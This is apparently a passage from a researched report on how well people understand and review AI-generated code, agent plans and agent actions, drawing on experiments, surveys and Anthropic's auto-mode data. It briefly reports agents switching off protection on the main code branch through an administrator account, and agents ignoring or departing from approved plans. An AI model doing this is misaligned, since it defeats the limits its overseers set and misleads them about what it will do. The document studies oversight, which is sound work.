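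Reviewers' confidence barely changed in the study by Tufano and colleagues, which goes against the idea that AI help always makes reviewers overconfident. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the AI's comments pointed out possible problems without helping reviewers understand the program, so reviewers had no reason to feel more certain, but the study did not test comprehension.

The experiment is small and the model is old. A current model would find more of the planted problems, and developers would probably then report more of them, as the third group did. That group received a complete list, kept nearly all of it, and reported nearly every planted problem. Their reviews were excellent because of the list, since developers given an incomplete one found few of the missing problems through their own reading.

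Comments can also direct reviewers' attention usefully. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and others with 85 participants, in which seeing earlier comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

AI suggestions also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking them. When Meta showed the suggestions only to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, the delay disappeared. The reviewers were evidently checking the AI's output rather than simply accepting it, but this took time that the tool was supposed to save.

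### Whether people understand code they made with AI

Researchers have run more experiments on people who write code with AI than on people who review code. Those experiments are still relevant to review because people who direct an AI tool, like reviewers, have to judge code they didn't write, and because reviewers depend on authors to answer their questions.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had written, code they had generated with AI and code they had never seen. Each participant solved one small programming task alone and another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find the errors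 without AI help. Participants did not know about this test in advance, so they had no special reason to study the code.

| | Wrote the code | Generated it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found, adjusted for task and experience | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

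People therefore understood generated code less well than their own, but much better than unfamiliar code. Programming took about 15 minutes with AI and 25 without, while searching the generated code for errors took only half a minute longer. Participants who copied more of the AI's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

The participants in the third column were closest to a reviewer's position. Like Karl, they had a description of what the code should do and had not helped write it. They missed a third of the errors in one short function, even though they knew it contained some. The experiment did not let them ask an AI tool for help, as a real reviewer could, so the results show how much they missed without an AI explanation but not whether one could have helped them find the rest.

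Having written the code helps reviewers partly because they remember it. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code, and 34% of those in the generated code, by remembering what the original looked like. Memory helps with errors added later, but it would not have helped Ines, whose mistake was in the code from the start.

Participants who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster, whereas in the experiment with assertions, confidence did not predict accuracy. This may be because Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of code they had just worked on, tested and often corrected. A reviewer who has only read an explanation has had fewer chances to discover a misunderstanding.

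### Faster work on an existing codebase

Oertel and colleagues used tasks that fitted into one function. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave 15 graduate students an existing web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They had up to 30 minutes for each feature, and after each one they took a 15-point test on how the application worked.

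With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests on average, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores hardly changed, at 7.9 points without Copilot and 7.3 with it. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution and scored 5 points on comprehension.

All 15 students used Copilot second, after working in the same application for half an hour. That familiarity should have raised their second scores, so the lack of improvement is evidence against Copilot, though the students may also have been tired. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

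The test included questions about what would happen if someone removed a piece of code, which is similar to asking what else a change affects. Students whose programming improved most with Copilot tended to do worse on these questions than they had without it. This pattern was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it only justifies another look in a larger study.

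Qiao, Shihab and colleagues also recorded what the students did. The eight with the higher comprehension scores each went back about 11 times to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with twice for the other seven. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the higher-scoring ones 8%. This may be because inspecting code builds understanding and reading AI output does not, or because better programmers inspect more code and need Copilot less.

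Oertel and colleagues summarise two other experiments, which suggest that people understand less when they delegate more to AI. In a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers had to learn a Python library that was new to them. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In a study of 54 students by Balepur and others, those who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code and could explain its purpose less well than those who used a chatbot.

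None of this proves that reviewers learn little from AI. The people in these experiments wanted working code, and most used AI to get it. Ten of the 15 students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application, but one explained that they had never really asked it to. A reviewer who asks an AI tool why a function exists is using it to understand code rather than to write it. In addition, Shen and Tamkin's trial studied how people learn a library, while a reviewer usually needs to know how a specific system fits together.

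The experiments are more informative about authors than about reviewers. They suggest that people know less about code they generated than about code they wrote, which may be one reason why reviewers at Microsoft now meet more authors who cannot explain their changes.

### The gate that authors used to pass

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that AI has removed a safeguard that programmers never had to think about. Without AI, programmers had to understand unfamiliar code before they could make a difficult change to it. If they didn't, they usually failed, which showed them that they hadn't understood it. Spinellis calls this a "control gate". When an AI tool writes a change that passes the automated tests, programmers get no comparable sign of whether they understand it. They have to judge their own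 understanding, and they may accept the change because they wrongly believe they understand it.

Spinellis then gives reasons to expect people to judge badly. People with little skill tend to overestimate it, partly because noticing their mistakes would take the same skill. People also believe they can explain how things work until someone asks them to. In the original study of this illusion, researchers asked students about devices such as sewing machines and can openers. AI-written code looks plausible even where it is wrong. People also tend to accept what automated systems recommend and overlook what those systems miss.

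The Copilot experiment fits the central claim well, since students made working changes to an application that they understood no better than before. The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Participants judging assertions were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, but an AI review did not make reviewers noticeably more confident, and people's ratings of code they had just produced were somewhat accurate. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are at greater risk, while Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy. Their participants were aged 18 to 42, however, so few can have had decades of practice.

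The gate also never applied to reviewers. Karl could always approve a change without understanding it, and no failure would have stopped him. The clinic was protected only because Ines had to understand enough to write the change, and even that did not reveal the reception screen. AI has weakened the protection authors provided, so the reviewer's understanding matters more than it did, but reviewers are no better than before at telling whether they understand a change.

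This suggests restoring a check on whether reviewers understand the code. A reviewer who had to predict what `free_slots` returns at 3 p.m. for a patient standing at the reception desk, and then ran the code, would discover a misunderstanding at once. Reading an explanation gives no such feedback, because it feels the same whether or not the reviewer has understood it.

### What practitioners disagree about

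Programmers disagree about whether AI helps reviewers understand code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit discussions and used AI models to label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100. They then combined these arguments by hand into a map of 26 factors and 67 claims about how those factors influence one another.

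Some practitioners argue that AI makes reviewers more skilled because it handles routine problems, finds connections between files, and frees people to think about design and purpose. Others argue that a reviewer who looks only at design and purpose never learns how the code works, which one compared to tasting a dish without reading the recipe. Agarwal and colleagues take such remarks further and claim that focusing on high-level questions can leave a team knowing too little about its own code, even if its reviewers pay close attention.

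In the Microsoft survey, 43% of developers agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, and 38% disagreed. The two groups may have had different kinds of knowledge in mind. A reviewer can learn from an AI summary why a change was made and still be unable to fix it during an outage.

Some practitioners also say that the polish of AI-written code makes reviewers less vigilant. Others say it has made them more suspicious, and one reads every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues treat both reactions as real and suggest that suspicion can counteract the effect of polish, particularly among people who have seen the same AI tool give different answers to the same question. If so, a reviewer's experience with AI mistakes could matter as much as the quality of the explanation.

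They mark only three claims as openly contested. Two are about whether automated review improves the quality and security of code. The third is about whether review rules delay changes, which seems to depend on whether the rules cover every change or only risky ones.

These are arguments, and having many of them doesn't make them true. The sample includes companies that sell review tools and probably some text written by AI. The sample is useful because it turns vague disagreements into claims that researchers could test.

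The researchers began collecting opinions because their GitHub data was ambiguous. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had directed the agent. If that developer counts as a reviewer, agents' changes get more independent review than people's, and less if not. The comprehension gap experiment suggests why neither answer is satisfactory. Someone who directs an AI tool knows the code less well than an author but better than an outsider, and lacks the fresh view that makes a second person useful.

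### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Most of the explanations and comments in these experiments restated code the person could already see, or pointed to a problem in it. Microsoft's engineers had more difficulty with code that the diff does not show. Tufano and colleagues mention one experiment, by Hanam and others, on helping reviewers with such code. Eleven people reviewed changes with and without a tool that works out which other parts of a program a change affects. With the tool, they found more bugs and worked quickly. The tool's output was not an AI explanation, and 22 reviews is a small sample, but the tool gave reviewers the sort of fact that Karl needed.

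AI tools could also supply such facts, for example through the summaries of agents' logs that Estes and colleagues propose, but researchers still need to test whether this helps reviewers. Rahman and colleagues surveyed practitioners about accepting AI-written changes, and they say the field still needs controlled studies of reviewers' trust in automation and of how well reviewers judge their own accuracy.

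The order in which reviewers see the code and the AI review may also matter. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code and submit their own comments before they see the AI review, so that it adds to their reading without influencing it. This saves no time, and it works only if reviewers do the first reading properly, which a tired reviewer who knows that an AI review is coming may not. Developers at Microsoft suggested useful remedies for most of their difficulties with AI review, such as wordy or inaccurate comments, but none for relying on it too much.

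It seems sensible, then, to ask AI for statements that a reviewer can check quickly. If the AI tells Karl "The reception screen also calls this function" and points him to the line of code, he can open it and see within a minute that the change breaks the screen. Checking "This change is safe to merge" would take him as long as the review itself, so he would probably just believe it.

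## What this implies for approving long AI-generated plans and agent actions

Karl could check a claim about the reception screen because the code already existed. People who supervise coding agents often have to decide before any new code exists. In a plan approval, a person lets an AI system carry out a multi-step plan it has written. In an action approval, a person lets an agent take a single action it has requested, such as running a command or reading a file.

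The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode. In this mode, the agent reads the code without changing it, then writes a document that lists the files it plans to change and describes the changes. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent starts work once the developer accepts the plan.

Suppose the clinic wants to move to a new booking calendar, and an agent proposes a 60-step plan that includes copying the appointments, switching the website over, texting every patient a new confirmation and deleting the old database. Karl has to decide whether the agent may begin.

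### How plans differ from code changes

Some of what makes code changes hard to review also applies to plans, but plans lack some of the things that help reviewers of code:

| | Code change | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Reviewers lose track of large changes | The same, and steps can affect later steps |
| Reasons | Often missing from the description | Often missing, or mixed in with guesses |
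| Context | Much of it lies outside the diff | Much of it lies outside the plan |
| Tests | Usually run before approval | There may be nothing to run yet |
| Baseline | The diff shows old and new lines side by side | The plan may describe only the new state |
| Undoing | The team can usually restore the old code | Some steps, such as sending a text message, are final |

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. One would read at most a page of a plan before accepting it. Another described a plan that relied on a network connection that was ruled out several pages into another team's wiki. A third said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The agent could not have found those constraints in the code, and a reviewer from another team would not have known about them either. The clinic's reception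 screen had the same kind of problem.

Plans are usually in plain language and shorter than the code they lead to, and they are easy to correct because nobody has built anything yet. But an agent may not follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of 16,991 attempts by coding agents to solve programming problems. Good plans helped, poor plans led to worse results than no plan, and agents frequently departed from the plans they had. One of the ten practitioners barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan, which saves time only if the agent did what the plan described.

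### The open agency model

Some AI safety researchers want plan approval to protect people from systems far more capable than today's coding agents. In the more familiar picture of advanced AI, a single agent has goals, makes plans that nobody else can inspect, and acts on them. Drexler instead describes an "open agency", in which different systems do these jobs. Some propose a variety of plans on request, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while others monitor the results. Organisations already divide work this way when they build a factory or develop a drug. One highly capable model could fill several of the roles, because the proposal concerns how the roles relate, not how intelligent each system is.

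The proposal would make AI safer partly because a system that has to write down its plan for others to carry out can't easily keep it secret, and because somebody can refuse the plan before anything happens. Both advantages depend on readers understanding the plan. Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that humans may be able to interpret plans "with caveats", and adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. But a well-explained plan can still leave out a crucial fact. If Karl can't tell that step 58 will delete data the reception screen still needs, his power to refuse the plan doesn't protect the receptionists.

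The other protections would remain. An AI critic might notice the problem, a budget would limit the damage, and monitoring might stop the agent halfway. So an open agency could be safer than a single secretive agent even if the people approving its plans understood little. But those people would have less control than their power of approval suggests, and they would depend on the critics not sharing the planner's blind spots. Waiting for people to read plans also makes an open agency slower than a system that acts without waiting for approval, so its owners would always have a reason to shorten the reading.

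davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. As summarised in a later *roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, the system would learn a model of the world, ask people how desirable they find various possible futures, and then plan using the model and their answers. People could judge outcomes without following every step, but they would have to know whether the model predicts those outcomes correctly. davidad has since replaced the draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

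### Allowing only plans that people fully understand

A stricter rule would let an AI system carry out a plan only if the approver understands every step, the reason for it and its effects, including those on other steps. Bodkin and colleagues come close to this rule when they discuss AI systems that copy or improve themselves. They cite a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should do this without "explicit human approval and assistance", and argue that organisations can't meaningfully follow the statement without understanding what the AI wrote. But their audits require less than the stricter rule, since a team can share the understanding.

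The strict rule would keep reviewers from approving a step merely because it looked plausible, and it would give developers of AI systems a strong reason to make the systems' plans simple.

The rule would forbid many useful plans, including some whose results are easy to check. An AI system might produce a better rota for the clinic's doctors by comparing millions of combinations. Karl could check that the rota covers every shift and that nobody works two at once, but the rule would forbid it because he could not follow how the system arrived at it. It would rule out more and more useful plans as AI systems became better than people at planning.

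The rule would also require as much understanding for harmless plans as for dangerous ones. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That is sensible for an experiment on a copy of the booking site, but not for deleting a database. Accepting plans this way sometimes created extra work later. One practitioner spent 30 minutes on a deployment problem that they would have avoided by reading a section they had skipped.

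An organisation also couldn't rely on people to apply the rule themselves, because they can sincerely believe they understand a change when they don't, as Karl did with Ines's. To enforce the rule, it would have to test people's understanding before each approval, which would slow the work further.

Felder and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which they call justified delegation. Approvers do not need to understand the whole codebase, but they should be able to judge the plan's scope, its assumptions and the evidence for them, and they should have to approve the plan again if any of these changes. This standard seems more practical, but it helps only if the plan states the assumptions that could make the plan fail if they are wrong.

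### Sixty steps and 1,770 pairs

The clinic's plan shows why plans quickly become harder to understand fully as they grow. Each of the 60 steps could interact with any of the other 59, which gives 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. At only ten seconds per pair, Karl would need almost five hours to check them all. Doubling the plan to 120 steps would give 7,140 pairs, about four times as many.

Now suppose the agent divides the plan into six blocks of ten steps and briefly states what each block needs from the others and what it changes for them. Each block contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so there are 270 pairs inside blocks. The six blocks form another 15 pairs. Karl now has to make 285 comparisons instead of 1,770, which takes about 48 minutes at ten seconds each.

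The other 1,500 pairs of steps can still conflict. Comparing the statements for two blocks replaces checking 100 of these pairs, each with one step from each block, which works only if the statements mention every effect that matters. Suppose step 17, in the second block, switches the website to the new calendar, and step 58, in the last block, deletes the old database. The second block's statement reads "The website and reminder emails now use the new calendar." This is true and does not conflict with deleting the old database. But it does not mention that reception still reads from the old database, so Karl could make all 285 comparisons carefully and still approve the plan.

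Even an agent that states most of the effects between blocks will often leave out at least one. If ten effects cross from one block to another and the agent has an independent 90% chance of stating each, it has only about a 35% chance of stating all ten.

Real reviewers don't compare every pair of steps, and most steps in most plans have nothing to do with each other. Some faults also occur only when three steps combine, so comparing pairs would miss them. The numbers therefore indicate how the work grows, not how long it takes. That growth suggests dividing plans where few effects cross from one part to another, as programmers already try to do with large programs.

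### How closely people check agents' actions

Approving actions one at a time avoids the problem of length, because each decision is small. But there are many decisions, and people often make them without much thought.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and kept 203 responses after strict screening. They asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one type this way. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

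Developers who were careful with code were not much more careful with actions than other developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. That difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that a code reviewer examines something that exists and can return to it later, while someone approving an action must predict its effects in the middle of other work, and those effects may never show up in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were somewhat more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands.

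Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These figures count anyone who habitually approves even one of the seven types of action without much checking. That includes developers who sensibly approve a harmless command they have seen many times, so the figures don't measure negligence. They are also self-reported by volunteers. The respondents' answers about code come closer to measuring missing understanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

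Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

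That is plausible, and for many tasks it is probably a better use of attention. But it protects against harm only if the person notices the problem before the agent has finished. Not every interruption was a safety check, either. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used its own AI model to make these classifications.

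### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that, on most plans, an automated classifier decides on most actions by default instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites as one reason that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. The company therefore also ran an experiment.

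An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not its purpose. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

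Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the classifier. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person also approve actions in this way therefore adds about half a percentage point to the share of commands that an automated check stops.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret, because people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about these results, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts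 that the classifier is better than asking people to approve actions one by one. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

People evidently treat plans differently. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that they read at least part of them. At another company, engineers had to approve a list of intended file changes before the agent wrote any code, and they approved 82% of these plans. Neither figure shows whether people rejected the right plans.

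### What people notice in plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can recognise a flawed plan. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant wrote correct plans for three tasks and flawed ones for the other three. Only some participants could edit the plans.

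Participants who could not edit the plans trusted flawed and correct ones about equally. Between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome, compared with 81% to 97% for each correct plan. Their trust in the flawed plans was sometimes justified, since the assistant carried out one of them correctly 78% of the time. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and the participants were not experts in the tasks.

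Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. That plan had combined two currency transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Editing made another flawed plan and all three correct plans worse. Participants also found planning with the assistant more mentally demanding and frustrating when they had to edit.

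The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request while carrying it out, so reading the plan more carefully beforehand would not have revealed the fault. The success rate rose from about 5% to about 22% when participants could check and correct each step as it happened.

Felder and colleagues tried to make plans easier to judge. Their tool, Waypoint, has the agent mark each important assumption with its evidence, list the alternatives it rejected, and state how to tell that a step has succeeded. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode.

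| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first plan to acceptance, on average | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers used the extra time to ask for more tests and correct more requirements. They did no better on a comprehension quiz, although 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase in general, so it could have missed a real improvement. The experiment shows that a better format made people more willing to approve a plan, but not that they understood it better.

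The agents then carried out all 32 plans. Every result passed the researchers' tests for the requested behaviour, even one in which the agent wrote only the server code and left out the planned web and mobile screens. Sixteen agents working without a plan also passed, so the tests could not show whether reviewing the plans had improved the software. The last row of the table is more informative, showing that agents ignored seven of the 18 requests that developers had added to ordinary plans, mostly for tests or final checks. Agents using Waypoint had a better record, but this could equally be due to its clearer plans or to its instruction to record evidence for each step.

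Other studies examine how people check an agent's work as it happens or afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In one, people who missed an error often defended the answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. In another, a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

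This pattern is worrying because a plan consists almost entirely of process. Each step in the clinic's plan is reasonable, and the damage comes from a fact that no step mentions.

### What each remedy costs

Teams could respond in several ways, and for most of them the evidence is thin:

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter plans | More approvals | Reviewers find more of the defects in small code changes |
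| Staged approval | The agent waits for a person at every stage | Checking each step clearly helped with one everyday task in six |
| Required reasons | About ten more minutes per plan with Waypoint | Better requests, but no measurable gain in understanding |
| Attention by risk | Someone has to recognise the risky steps in advance | Attention falls as requests accumulate, so fewer requests should help |
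| Reversible actions | Backups, test copies and restricted access | Little direct testing, but the protection works even if the approver misses a fault |
| Agent review | Models may share blind spots | Caught 89% of dangerous commands, against 13.6% for people |
| Comprehension checks | Minutes for a few questions, about 45 auditor hours for a full audit | No trial yet of whether they prevent harm |

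Splitting a plan into too many approvals can lead people to stop reading what they approve. If Karl approved the 60 steps one by one, each would be easy to understand, but by step 40 he would probably be pressing "yes" without reading. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews said repeated confirmations had trained him to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Six stages are probably better than one approval or sixty, especially if Karl can see the results of each stage before he approves the next.

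Another option is for the agent to stop only when it has a question. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent, before carrying out a plan, looks for unclear choices with serious consequences. It must ask the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. But an agent can ask only about choices it recognises as unclear. If the agent had assumed that only the website used the old database, it would have had nothing to ask Karl.

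Required reasons have the same weakness, though they take little effort to provide. As with explanations of code, the most useful reasons are those the approver can check. If the reason given is that no other program has read from the old database since Friday, Karl can check that against the database's own log.

Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on anyone spotting a fault. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A person approves each series of experiments once, on a card that lists the samples the agent may use, the goal, the method and the maximum number of injections. The agent then works without further approval, but the software checks everything it submits against those limits. The person only has to decide whether anything inside the limits could do unacceptable harm, and doesn't have to foresee each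 experiment.

Such limits hold only if the agent can't change them. At the London start-up where agents approved changes from the technical lead's account, Manji found that agents had also switched off the protection on the main version of the code to merge individual changes. They could do this because the account had administrator rights. Willison would go further and keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker tricked the agent.

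Making actions reversible has limits too. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible. But if each action in a 60-action plan independently had that chance of being irreversible, the plan would have a 38% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many plans will contain none and a few will contain several. This is a good reason for approvers to find those actions first and spend most of their time on them.

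Agent review has the strongest result in the table, but only for the narrow task of catching dangerous commands that were recognisable from their text. The fault in the clinic's plan instead depends on a fact about reception. An agent could find that fact by searching the code if it has access to reception's program.

These remedies work better together than alone, and the clinic could easily combine most of them. The agent would first carry out the whole plan on a copy of the booking system. It would need separate approvals to text patients and to delete anything, and the old database would stay available for a month after the switch. Before approving the deletion, Karl would have to list, without help, the programs that still used the old database, then check his list against the log. He would write "none", but the log would show a connection from reception that morning.
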